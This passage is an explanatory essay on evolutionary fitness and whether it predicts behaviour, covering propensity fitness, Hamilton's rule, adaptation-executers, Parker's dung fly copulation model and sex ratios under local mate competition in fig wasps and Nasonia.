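# Fitness and prediction: can behaviour be foreseen from what a system was selected for?

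## What does it mean to say that organisms are judged by a fitness function?

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a heritable trait, to later generations. Every living thing descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, and biologists explain many features of organisms by asking how they helped those ancestors leave descendants. People often describe this using a term from computing, where a fitness function is a rule, written by a programmer, that scores candidate solutions and so determines which ones the program copies into the next round. In this analogy, organisms are the candidates, nature supplies the fitness function, and organisms should behave in whatever way earns a high score.

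The claim that organisms are judged by a fitness function is partly right, but nobody writes the function in nature, and its scores summarise births and deaths that have already happened. Whether the function can also be used to predict behaviour is a harder question, and the answer depends on which of several claims the speaker means.

### Natural selection and two senses of fitness

*Fitness*, by Ramsey and Pence, gives the standard requirements for natural selection, which go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, offspring must inherit the variation, and the variants must differ in fitness. When all three hold, the variant that reproduces better tends to become more common.

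In an invented example, a population of 10,000 mice has 100 brown mice and 9,900 grey ones. For simplicity, each mouse has one parent and inherits its colour. A grey mouse has a 30% chance of leaving no offspring, a 40% chance of leaving one and a 30% chance of leaving two, which averages 1.0. Owls find brown mice slightly harder to see, so a brown mouse has a 20% chance of leaving none, a 50% chance of leaving one and a 30% chance of leaving two, which averages 1.1. The next generation should then have about 110 brown mice and 9,900 grey ones. The brown share has risen from 1% to 1.1%, which a naturalist would probably miss. But the ratio of brown to grey grows by a tenth every generation, without the mice doing anything to cause it, so brown mice are the majority after 49 generations and 99% of the population after 97. A food shortage that kills both colours at the same rate doesn't change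 these shares.

The averages of 1.1 and 1.0 are expected fitness. Realised fitness is the number of offspring that a particular mouse actually leaves, which is zero for a brown mouse that an owl catches in its first week. Ramsey and Pence explain why fitness should not be defined as realised fitness, even though biologists can count it. If "fitter" only means "left more offspring", then saying that the fitter mice left more offspring explains nothing. The definition also rules out genetic drift, the change in a trait's frequency that comes from luck. Drift is strongest in small populations. If there had been only three brown mice, an owl could have caught them all in one night and permanently removed the better colour.

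The test case in *fitness as a function* (1986) is a pair of identical twins who grew up in the same environment, one with many offspring and one with none. Their expected fitness is the same, although their realised fitness differs. Philosophers call this view the propensity interpretation because it treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness*, a fit organism may "unluckily" never reproduce.

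Averages can also mislead. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which one kind of organism leaves two offspring every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after ten years the steady line has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the fluctuating line has 3⁵ = 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is the figure after nine years.) So the expected number of offspring in the next generation does not always determine which kind selection favours, and philosophers still disagree about whether one formula can cover every case. To write down a fitness function for a species, a biologist has to choose an environment and a period of time.

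### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

A gene can also spread through relatives that carry copies of it. Inclusive fitness allows for this. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* defines it as an organism's own reproduction plus the effects for which it is responsible on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, written *r*, is about 0.5 between full siblings or between parent and child, and 0.125 between first cousins. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton used it to state when costly help can evolve:

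*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the gain in reproduction to the recipient and *c* is the loss to the helper.

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimate each term for a small bird they study near Sheffield. Predators destroy most of its nests. Pairs that lose their brood late in the season stop breeding for the year, and some of these birds, mostly males, feed another pair's chicks. One helper raises a male fledgling's chance of surviving to join the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. (The team counted males because young females usually leave the area.) With 8.9 fledglings in a brood, 53% of them male, that comes to 0.292 extra recruits. The average helper's relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so this adds 0.0467 to the helper's inclusive fitness. A helper also spares the father some work, which improves his survival and adds another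 0.0012.

Against this, helping appears to lower the helper's own chance of living to the next breeding season by 0.23. The team multiplied that by the chance of producing a male recruit in a year (0.26) and by a male's relatedness to the young in his own nest (0.48, because a few have another father), which gives a cost of 0.0287:

0.0467 + 0.0012 = 0.0479 > 0.0287

The benefit exceeds the cost by about two thirds, but this result is less certain than figures given to four decimal places would normally be. The 95% interval for the extra recruits runs from 0.11 to 0.53, and the cost would exceed the benefit if the true value were below about 0.17. The survival cost is also uncertain. Helpers seem to be in better condition than birds that decline to help, so the team had to estimate how well the helpers would have survived had they not helped.

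Even if the estimates are right, the rule holds only on average. *The inclusive fitness controversy* states Hamilton's rule as a condition for a trait to become more frequent in a population, with *r*, *b* and *c* as population statistics, so it cannot be used to predict what any particular bird will do. Long-tailed tits recognise kin by calls learned while growing up, and they prefer to help kin. Yet a substantial proportion of helpers feed unrelated chicks, and Hatchwell and colleagues find that these birds gain nothing by it, directly or through relatives. Their explanation is that helping harms the helper little enough, and benefits kin enough when it reaches them, for selection to favour a fairly permissive rule about whom to help.

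### Sorting, behaving as if, and wanting

The statement that a fitness function judges organisms can therefore mean different things. It can mean that selection sorts heritable traits by their effect on reproduction, as it sorted the mice. It can mean that organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness, so an observer can predict what an animal will do by working out which option is fittest. Or it can mean that organisms want to maximise fitness, in the sense that an internal representation of descendants, or of copies of their genes, guides what they do.

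The sorting claim is hardly in dispute, but people easily slide from it to the others. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe this slide in a view they found throughout the literature of their time. On that view, organisms evolved to be maximisers of inclusive fitness and should therefore behave adaptively in their present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides answer that this is wrong if taken literally. An animal receives its genes at conception and has them because of what they did for its ancestors. The conditions it goes on to meet come later and played no part in that selection. Its behaviour will therefore suit the present only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways its mechanisms depend on.

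Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as their example. Mating between close relatives produces less healthy offspring, so selection favoured some means of avoiding it. Human ancestors could not inspect one another's genes, but children who spent their first years in close contact were usually siblings. The mechanism that evolved appears to use this cue, so that long contact in early childhood dampens later sexual interest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, even though they were available and genetically suitable partners. Fitness in the kibbutz does not explain this avoidance, and Tooby and Cosmides add that an explanation does not have to appeal to it.

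This case involves two kinds of explanation that are often confused. The selected function of a trait is the past effect that explains why selection kept it, which here is the avoidance of inbreeding. The proximate mechanism is the cue, drive, rule or circuit that produces the behaviour now, which here is the damping effect of a shared early childhood on sexual attraction. In an ordinary family, both lead to the same prediction. Unrelated kibbutz children who grew up together also avoided each other sexually, as someone who knew the mechanism would have predicted. Someone who knew only the function would have predicted no avoidance.

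Tooby and Cosmides complain that a researcher who holds the as-if claim can always rescue it. The researcher could suggest that strangers are easier to deceive than childhood companions, and so make more manipulable mates, and if that fails, could propose another hidden advantage. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it does not show that behaviour usually departs from what would maximise fitness. In the kibbutz the cue no longer indicated kinship, but for most of human history it presumably did.

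The as-if claim does well in some cases. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) followed 2,230 litters in the Yukon over 19 years and recorded five cases of a nursing female adopting another female's young. Every adopter was kin to the orphan, and *rb* exceeded *c* each time, where *c* was the reduced survival of her own litter. In two other cases, a related female nursing nearby did not adopt, and by the same calculation adopting would have lowered her inclusive fitness. The calculation matched the females' behaviour in all seven cases, although in two of the adoptions the estimated margin was only 0.0002.

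Even this record falls short of maximising. Two of the adopters had just lost their own litters, and on the paper's figures a second orphan would have raised their inclusive fitness further. Each took one. The team could not confirm that a second was still there to take, so the point is suggestive only, but it marks a difference that is easy to miss: an act can pass Hamilton's test while a better act is available. (Whether selection drives organisms toward a maximum at all is a mathematical dispute of its own.)

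A good match between behaviour and fitness also doesn't reveal a motive. Researchers don't know how red squirrels judge kinship. In earlier experiments, young squirrels moved to another female's nest grew as fast as her own young, which suggests that females do not tell related from unrelated young once they are in the nest. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that the female knew the orphan's mother and responds to the orphan on that basis. A squirrel that followed a rule like this, and limited how many young she nursed, could show the same behaviour as one that computed *rb* − *c*. The as-if claim could therefore be true of every squirrel in the Yukon even if none of them had the motive.

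Tooby and Cosmides have a more general argument against the motive claim. Fitness is a long-run expectation relative to alternative designs, so an organism cannot observe it when it acts. They imagine a six-month-old infant whose body devotes 12% of its metabolic activity to the immune system instead of 14%. The difference may affect reproduction at age 42, but the infant cannot observe that effect or compare its life with a sample of alternatives. Selection can act on such differences because it works across many bodies and many generations. They conclude that a general-purpose maximiser of inclusive fitness is impossible.

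The argument shows only that no creature can detect fitness directly in its surroundings, so whatever guides its behaviour from moment to moment must be something it can detect, such as warmth, sweetness or a familiar call. A creature that can make long-range plans might still adopt having descendants as a goal and pursue it by guesswork, since people pursue many goals whose achievement they cannot observe in advance. But the sorting claim does not guarantee that people will have descendants as a goal.

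### "Adaptation-executers" and the chess computer

Tooby and Cosmides describe humans as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". An adaptation is a mechanism that evolved by selection because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors, and executing it means running it on whatever inputs the present environment provides. Tooby and Cosmides allow that this can involve elaborate planning, but they hold that people plan for cues that were associated with fitness in ancestral environments, whether or not they still are.

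The word "strivers" makes the phrase a claim about motives. In a 1992 chapter the same two authors wrote "fitness-maximizers" instead, which also sounds like a denial that organisms behave as if they were maximising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the later wording in the title of his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Its main example is the human taste for sugar and fat, but its remarks about a screwdriver make the general point more clearly. The screwdriver's cause is an idea in a designer's mind, its shape is a matter of metal and plastic, its consequences may include a cut hand, and its meaning depends on whoever picks it up. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself, so a Phillips screwdriver does not change shape when someone uses it on a flat-head screw. Yudkowsky treats an evolved trait in the same way. A long run of ancestral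 successes caused the taste bud, and the organism now contains a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that reinforces eating.

A reader objected in the comments that calling organisms adaptation-executers and denying that they are fitness-maximisers is like calling Deep Blue an instruction executor and denying that it maximises the expected value of its chess positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, won by executing instructions. The two descriptions are compatible, because "executing" describes how a system acts and "maximising" explains why it acts that way. The reader added that organisms maximise *expected* fitness, and that their expectations can be wrong, just as Deep Blue could misjudge a position and lose.

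Other commenters replied that Deep Blue's program assigns values to positions and uses them to choose moves, whereas most organisms contain nothing that assigns a value to prospects of reproduction. They also questioned the word "expected". If someone who uses contraception, or who dies by suicide before having children, still counts as maximising expected fitness under mistaken expectations, then the description fits any behaviour and predicts none. The objector answered that illness, injury and unfamiliar surroundings cause exceptions to many sound generalisations without making them empty.

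The objector is right that executing and maximising are compatible, which the slogan obscures when read as a flat opposition. An opponent who knows nothing of Deep Blue's code does well to assume that it will find the strong move. That assumption works because Deep Blue's designers built a measure of chess advantage into the program, which applies it afresh to positions that no one has seen before. If the rules changed so that the player who loses all the pieces wins, the same code would go on defending its king. The assumption that Deep Blue plays to win was reliable across an enormous range of positions but would fail outside it, and only examining the mechanism would have shown the limits of that range.

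Organisms have many separate mechanisms, each responding to its own cues, rather than a comparable measure of fitness. Each mechanism may stop promoting fitness under different conditions. Selection on inclusive fitness shaped both the squirrels' behaviour and the kibbutz children's, but only the squirrels' behaviour still promoted it. When does knowing what a system was selected for tell us what it will do?

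## What must be added to fitness before it predicts any behaviour?

Opponents of Darwin's theory have long used Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" against it. If the fittest are by definition the organisms that survive and reproduce, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. It could not help anyone predict what an animal will do, because whatever the successful animals did would count as fit. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in ways that support this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry quotes Conrad Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

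Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, replies in the textbook *Philosophy of Biology* (1993) that a phrase is neither true nor false, so the critic has to say which statement is supposed to be empty. One candidate is that today's traits exist because they were the fittest available to some ancestral population. This is false as a generalisation, and therefore not empty, since luck, mutation and migration can also make a trait universal. Another is that one trait is fitter than another if it gives its bearers a better chance of surviving or a larger expected number of offspring. This is true by definition, but a theory that contains a definition can also make claims that evidence could contradict. Darwin's two main claims, that all life is related and that selection is the principal cause of its diversity, are of this kind because they are about history.

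Sober also concedes to the critics that many general models in evolutionary biology are mathematical truths of the form "if these conditions hold, this follows". In the invented mouse population, observation could refute the claim that brown mice average 1.1, but not the calculation that averages of 1.1 and 1.0 lead to a brown majority after 49 generations.

### Fitness as a disposition

That claim can be refuted only if "1.1" means more than the number of offspring that brown mice actually left. Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) developed the propensity interpretation to supply that further meaning. On their view, a count of offspring is evidence about fitness, as a run of coin tosses is evidence about whether a coin is fair. In the simplest version, *x* is fitter than *y* in a given environment if *x* is more likely than not to leave more offspring than *y*.

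The general principle that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring is close to a definition, as is "fragile glasses tend to break". Explanations of particular cases are more informative because they identify a cause, for example that this glass is fragile because of a flaw in its rim, or that brown mice are fitter because owls overlook them.

Equating fitness with the expected number of offspring also gets some cases wrong. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose all of them, and lines whose offspring numbers fluctuate are a problem too. Brandon therefore subtracted a correction that depends on the environment and the variance, but he left the form of that function to be worked out for each case. The encyclopedia entry objects that the list of corrections has no obvious end. Skewed distributions also matter, and selection favours higher variance under some conditions.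 Because the function is left unspecified, the formula offers a way to measure fitness case by case but hardly defines it.

Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a repair in 2013. They consider every line of descent that an organism might found, weight each by its probability, and take the growth rate over the long run:

*F* = exp( lim (1/*t*) · E[ln *φ*(*t*)] )

Here *φ*(*t*) is the number of descendants after *t* generations, E is the average over possible lines, and the limit lets *t* grow without end. For the line that alternates between one and three offspring, *F* is √3, or about 1.73, against 2 for the steady line, which does grow faster. An organism certain to leave one offspring also has a higher *F* than one with equal chances of leaving none or two. Both average one offspring, but the second organism's line will almost certainly die out eventually. The formula assumes that populations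 do not fluctuate chaotically, and in some cases it yields no stable value. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity view against the whole range of objections, partly by having the biologist specify the number of generations in advance.

A practical difficulty matters more for prediction. Suppose that past censuses put the fitness of two types in the ratio 7 to 3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers. The mismatch may be due to chance, or the estimate of 7 to 3 may have been wrong. Older censuses can't settle which, because chance could have produced their results too. The entry argues that the solution is to estimate fitness without counting offspring, by studying how well each type copes with its surroundings, which for the mice means studying owls and fur.

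Even if we knew an animal's fitness perfectly, we couldn't tell from it what the animal does. Sober remarks that a cockroach and a zebra may both have a 0.83 probability of surviving to adulthood, and nobody could work out from that number which of them grazes. Nor can we tell from fitness values which traits help an animal survive and reproduce. If brown fur had a fitness of 1.1 and always occurred together with long whiskers, long whiskers would have a fitness of 1.1 too, even if they were useless or slightly harmful. Sober makes this point about traits that always occur together in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*. His earlier chapter *Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) distinguishes fitness as a mathematical predictor of what will happen to a trait's frequency from fitness as an ecological descriptor of how organisms are suited to their environment. To foresee behaviour,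 we need a great deal of this ecological information.

### What an optimality model adds

An optimality model supplies that information in a form that permits a calculation. For example, the biologist Geoffrey Parker built a model in the 1970s to work out how many minutes a male yellow dung fly should copulate.

The modeller has to begin by specifying the options, because "the fittest behaviour" has meaning only relative to a set of alternatives. For the fly, these are the possible durations, from zero to a couple of hours. A male that could fertilise a female from a distance would do better than one using any of these durations, but no fly can do that, so the model excludes it.

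The next addition is a stand-in for fitness that a researcher can measure within an animal's life, which biologists call the currency. Nobody can follow a fly's descendants through the generations, so Parker used eggs fertilised per minute. This works only if more eggs per minute means more descendants, which would not hold for a male that raised his rate by taking fatal risks. McNamara, Houston and Collins use a more general currency, reproductive value, which is roughly an animal's expected future reproduction given its present state. A modeller can use it to compare actions as different as feeding and hiding, because each leaves the animal in a state with its own reproductive value.

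The model also needs constraints, which connect the options to the currency. A male cannot search for another female while he is copulating, and each extra minute of copulation fertilises fewer additional eggs than the last. The model must also specify what information the animal has. A male does best to invest differently in mated females and virgins, but he can do so only if he can tell them apart. The model also has to describe the environment, which determines how often females arrive and how many rivals are waiting. A change in any of these can change the best copulation duration, even though selection still favours the same thing.

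This list leaves out genes. The modeller assumes that offspring behave like their parents and that the fittest behaviour will spread, however it is actually inherited. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit (a phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour, as distinct from its genes). It appeals to researchers because they seldom know the genetics of a behaviour. Orzack and Sober (1994) give the rationale in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, which is that if a trait matters enough, natural selection should overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle.

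Genetics can prevent the best phenotype from becoming universal. People who inherit two copies of the sickle-cell gene suffer severe anaemia, and people with no copy are vulnerable to malaria. People with one copy have no anaemia and resist malaria, so they have the best phenotype of the three where malaria is common. But if everyone had one copy, about a quarter of their children would inherit two and another quarter none. A modeller who ignored genetics would therefore wrongly predict a population made up entirely of healthy, resistant people.

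Sober reports that population geneticists regard cases like sickle-cell, in which the gambit fails, as rare. The gambit can also fail when carriers of one copy do worst, because the gene for the best phenotype then does badly while it is scarce and may never spread. Biologists have documented few examples of this too, but that is weaker evidence that such cases are rare, because once selection has eliminated one of the two genes, nothing remains to show that a better outcome was blocked.

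### Forty-one minutes

Dung flies gather on fresh cowpats, where the males compete for females. A male copulates, guards the female for a while and then leaves to look for another. Parker first showed why guarding is worth the time. He irradiated some males with cobalt, so that their sperm could still fertilise eggs but the eggs would not develop. When an irradiated male mated first and a normal male second, about 80% of the eggs developed. In the reverse order, only about 20% did. The last male to mate therefore fathers most of the young, and a male that leaves too soon may lose most of them to the next one.

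Parker also measured how the share of eggs fertilised rises with time. It climbs quickly, then more and more slowly, and reaches all of the eggs after about 100 minutes. Call this curve *G*(*t*), where *t* is the time spent copulating. Searching for a female and guarding her take another 156.5 minutes on average, which we can call *S*. A male who repeats the cycle gains eggs at the rate

*R*(*t*) = *G*(*t*) / (*S* + *t*)

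The best *t* makes *R* as large as possible. At the peak of *R* its slope is zero, and by the ordinary rule for differentiating a quotient this happens when

*G*′(*t*) = *G*(*t*) / (*S* + *t*)

The left side is the gain from one more minute with this female. The right side is the average gain per minute over the whole cycle, including the long unproductive stretches. The male should stay until the gain from another minute falls to this average. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem.

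Parker used a graph to find the optimal copulation time. He plotted the fertilisation curve with 156.5 minutes of search and guarding marked off to its left, then drew straight lines from the start of the cycle to points on the curve. The slope of each line is a rate of fertilisation, and the steepest line is the tangent, which meets the curve at 41 minutes. The flies copulate for about 36 minutes on average (Sober also gives 35).

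Rough arithmetic shows why the predicted copulation time is well under 100 minutes. If a male fertilises 80% of the eggs in a copulation of the usual length, he gains 80% of a clutch every 192.5 minutes, or 0.416% a minute. A male that stayed for 100 minutes would fertilise the whole clutch, but his cycle would take 256.5 minutes. His rate would fall to 0.390% a minute, because the extra 64 minutes would add an average of only 0.31% each.

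By the same arithmetic, the five-minute gap probably makes very little difference to a male. Suppose that each of the missing minutes would have gained him 0.5% of a clutch. Staying until minute 41 would then raise his rate from 0.416% to 0.418%, or by about one part in 200. The curve is flat near its top, so quite different durations are almost equally good and selection between them is weak. The model is therefore better at ruling out five minutes or two hours than at distinguishing 36 minutes from 41.

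The gap may have other causes. The best duration depends on the mix of virgin and mated females at the dung and on whether males can tell them apart. A later model, in *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly*, adds the male's remaining sperm, the rate at which he meets females and the time of day, and assumes he does as well as possible over a day. How soon a male finds his next female also depends on what his rivals do, but allowing for this makes virtually no difference to the predicted duration.

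Sober knows of no reason to accept Parker's assumption that the 156.5 minutes of searching and guarding were settled before copulation time evolved. If searching, guarding and copulating evolved together, several combinations might be equally good. Selection could then explain why the flies have one of the good combinations, but chance might have decided which one.

### Patching the model

All of these suggestions are reasonable, but a critic might be suspicious of them because a modeller could probably have used sperm reserves, virgin females and the time of day to explain a result of 30 minutes, or 50.

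Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made this complaint about evolutionary biology in Britain and the United States. They accused their colleagues of breaking an organism into separate traits, inventing an adaptive story for each, and replacing any story that failed with another. If a trait looked imperfect, their colleagues explained it as a trade-off with some other demand, so that even imperfection became a product of adaptation. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on arches leaves such spaces, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made them for the mosaics. Organisms, too, may have features that are by-products of how they are built. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper attacked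 the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself, "which obviously happens".

Parker and John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, replied in a 1990 review of optimality theory. When a biologist asks why dung flies copulate for 36 minutes, they wrote, "the question is assumed to have an adaptive answer". The test covers everything the modeller added: the options open to the fly, the choice of eggs per minute as the currency, and the search time. They wanted to "lay to rest" the idea that anyone who uses such models must assume, or try to prove, that organisms are optimal. On this view, replacing a failed assumption is ordinary scientific work, just as an astronomer who finds a planet off its predicted course looks for an unseen body before rejecting the theory of gravity.

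The reply is a fair defence of the method, but if every mismatch counts against the added assumptions and none against selection, then no single match shows that fitness is a good guide to behaviour in general. Sober thinks this larger claim can still be tested, though only slowly, by seeing how often well-specified models succeed across many traits and species. Phrenologists could also always try another explanation, but people eventually dropped their research programme because it kept failing.

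Sober's discussion of a well-known game gives an idea of what a failure would look like. Two animals want the same resource, worth 50 units of fitness. "Hawks" fight for it, and a losing hawk suffers an injury costing 100. "Doves" only display, and when two of them meet, each loses 10 in wasted time. A hawk takes everything from a dove. The average payoffs are therefore −25 for a hawk against a hawk, 50 for a hawk against a dove, 0 for a dove against a hawk and 15 for a dove against a dove. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well when

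−25*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 15(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 7/12. Above that fraction doves do better, and below it hawks do, so selection pushes the population back towards it. Now suppose that a biologist finds a population in which 11/12 are hawks. Something is wrong, but it could be several things. Some force other than selection may be at work, the population may still be on its way to 7/12, or the biologist may have misjudged the payoffs.

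These diagnoses have different consequences. If the population is still changing, there should be fewer hawks a few generations later. If the payoffs were wrong, better measurements should yield 11/12 without further adjustment. An added assumption is credible when it predicts a result that nobody used in choosing it. The later dung fly model, for example, predicts that larger and better-fed males should copulate for longer and that a male's testes should shrink during the day. If none of that happened, its account of sperm reserves would be doubtful even if the model gave exactly 36 minutes.

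A vague prediction is much harder to disprove. "There will be both hawks and doves" fits 7/12 and 11/12 equally well, and "males will copulate for long enough to fertilise some eggs" would fit almost any fly. An average can also hide a failure. If half the males left after 10 minutes and half after 62, the mean would be 36, although hardly any male would be behaving as the model predicts. Parker's test was good because he measured the fertilisation curve and the search time separately from the behaviour he wanted to explain, so he had little room to adjust his prediction. Biologists who study sex ratios in wasps have even less room to adjust theirs, and can compare them with many more cases.

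## How well does fitness predict behaviour in the best-tested case?

The sex ratio, which biologists usually express as the proportion of offspring that are male, is unusually well suited to testing whether fitness predicts behaviour. It is a number, and a mother's options are simple because each egg becomes either a son or a daughter. Its effects on fitness are also fairly easy to work out, so Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, think that biologists can expect theory and data to agree in amount as well as direction. Parker had to measure a fertilisation curve and a search time to predict how long a dung fly copulates, whereas predicting the sex ratio in some wasps requires little more than the number of mothers that lay eggs in the same place.

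### Fisher's argument for equal investment

Darwin nearly explained why most species produce about as many sons as daughters. Carl Düsing worked out the main idea in 1884, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher made it famous in 1930.

Every offspring has one father and one mother. If a population has 100 females and 50 males, and each female has two offspring, the average male fathers four. A parent that produces sons will then have twice as many grandchildren per child as a parent that produces daughters, so any heritable tendency to have more sons will spread until males are no longer scarce. If males become too common, a tendency to have more daughters will spread instead. The sex ratio is stable when the population invests equally in sons and daughters, which means equal numbers if they take the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, the stable ratio is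 one son for every two daughters, and the average son has twice as many offspring as the average daughter.

A population would produce more offspring if it had few males instead of an equal sex ratio, but any mother who then had more sons would do better than her neighbours. The equal ratio persists because it is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour that no rare alternative can outcompete once nearly everyone adopts it.

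Biologists can predict very little about any one parent from Fisher's argument, because once the population is balanced, a mother with only sons can expect as many grandchildren as a mother with only daughters. To predict what each mother will do, they need a case in which her choice affects how her sons fare.

### Brothers who compete for the same mates

William Hamilton found such a case in 1967. In many small insects, the offspring mate where they hatch, and only the daughters then leave to lay eggs elsewhere. If one mother laid all the eggs in a patch, her sons compete only with each other, and only for their sisters. Once there are enough sons to mate with every daughter, another son gives her no more grandchildren. Biologists call this local mate competition.

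Suppose that *n* unrelated mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in each patch. One of them produces a proportion *x* of sons, and all the others produce a proportion *y*. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, write her fitness as

*w* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts her sons' matings, which are her sons' share of all the males in the patch multiplied by the number of females there. If *y* is stable, a mother cannot gain by moving slightly away from it, so the slope of *w* must be zero where *x* equals *y*. Differentiating with respect to *x* and then setting *x* = *y* gives

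−1 − 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*) / (*ny*) = 0

Each part has a plain meaning. A mother who replaces a daughter with a son loses the daughter, which is the −1. Her sons would have had a 1/*n* chance of mating with that daughter, so she loses that too. In return, the new son obtains the average male's (1 − *y*)/*y* matings, but he takes one in every *n* of them from his own brothers. Multiplying through by *ny* leaves (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*) = (*n* + 1)*y*, and therefore

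*y* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n*)

For two mothers, the predicted proportion of sons is a quarter. If each lays 100 eggs and 25 of them are sons, each has 75 daughters and her sons obtain 75 of the 150 matings. Her daughters and her sons' matings add up to 150. A mother who laid 50 sons while the other laid 25 would total 133, and one who laid 10 would total 137. If both laid only 5 sons, each would total 190, but this more productive arrangement is unstable because a mother who switched to 25 would total 217.

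Wasps need a correction because of how they determine sex. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can choose an egg's sex by releasing or withholding stored sperm (except where a selfish chromosome that some *Nasonia* males carry overrides her). When brothers mate with sisters, a daughter can inherit the same gene from both parents, which makes her more closely related to her mother. A son has no father, so inbreeding does not change his relatedness to her. The correction uses the inbreeding coefficient, *F*, which is the probability that a female's two copies of a gene descend from a single ancestral copy. The stable proportion of sons becomes

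*y* = [(*n* − 1) / (2*n*)] × [(1 + *F*) / (1 + 2*F*)]

If every patch has *n* mothers, *F* settles at 1/(4*n* − 3), which is 0.2 for two mothers. The stable proportion is then 1/4 × 1.2/1.4 = 3/14, or about 0.214. Gardner and Hardy (2020) derive the correction in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, and their formulas show that it comes from a change in a mother's genetic stake in a daughter's eggs relative to the sperm that fertilise them. The two stakes are equal without inbreeding, but at *F* = 0.2 her stake in the eggs is a third larger.

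| Mothers per patch | Sons, basic formula | *F* if every patch has this number | Sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.077 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.027 | 0.438 |

The formula gives zeros for a lone mother because it assumes that every female finds a mate. A lone mother with no sons would leave her daughters unmated, so biologists read the zeros as "just enough sons". For larger numbers of mothers, the formula predicts that the proportion of sons will be below a half, will rise with the number of mothers, and will be lower in more inbred species.

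### Counting wasps in figs

Pollinating fig wasps closely meet the conditions of Hamilton's model. A mated female squeezes into a fig through a tiny opening and lays her eggs in the flowers that line the inside. When the next generation matures, the males mate with the females inside the fig, then cut a tunnel through its wall, and the females leave through it. In many species the mothers die inside, so a researcher can open a fig, count the dead mothers, and compare that number with the sex ratio of the offspring.

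In the 1980s the biologist Allen Herre did this for figs that wasps had entered naturally. He also extended the theory to species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig, since the usual number determines how inbred the wasps are. The more inbred species tended to produce fewer sons, as the formula predicts. Herre and colleagues later reviewed 23 species and judged the support for the theory strong. They noted that Hamilton's own fig wasp data fitted it least well.

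Other researchers cover figs with mesh bags and put a chosen number of females inside. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II. On applying the theory*, tested the predictions on fig wasps. The results strongly supported the direction of the predictions, but the wasps consistently laid fewer sons than the existing formulas predicted. Frank replaced several unrealistic assumptions and got a much closer match. But he made these changes after seeing the data, and he wrote that "further work will be required" before anyone could claim a close fit.

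Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compile 36 data sets on 25 species. As the number of mothers increased, the proportion of sons fell in only two of the 33 data sets that include figs with two mothers, and in only one of the 25 that include figs with three. Fitness therefore predicts the direction of the effect impressively well.

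The amounts agree less well with the predictions. On average, the proportion of sons was 0.015 lower than the formula predicts in broods from two mothers, and 0.043 lower in broods from three. The predictions lie between 0.17 and 0.25 for two mothers and between 0.22 and 0.33 for three, depending on inbreeding, so these errors are not large, but they are mostly in the same direction. Sixteen of 24 species fell below the prediction for two mothers, and 17 of 20 for three. Measurement error alone would have scattered the species about evenly on both sides.

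Lone mothers lay about 12% sons, but it is hard to say how many would be just enough, because males have to dig the exit tunnel as well as mate. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a single male digs out 63% of the time and four males do so 89% of the time, and if they fail, their sisters die inside the fig.

### What *Nasonia* mothers respond to

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays up to 40 eggs in a fly pupa. Its males cannot fly, so they stay where they emerge and compete for females, most of which mate once and then leave. Shuker and colleagues used this species to test a new prediction. Suppose one female lays in a pupa, and a second female later lays in a fresh pupa next to it. The first female's sons will still be there when the second female's daughters emerge, but most of the first female's daughters will have left by the time the second female's sons are ready to mate.

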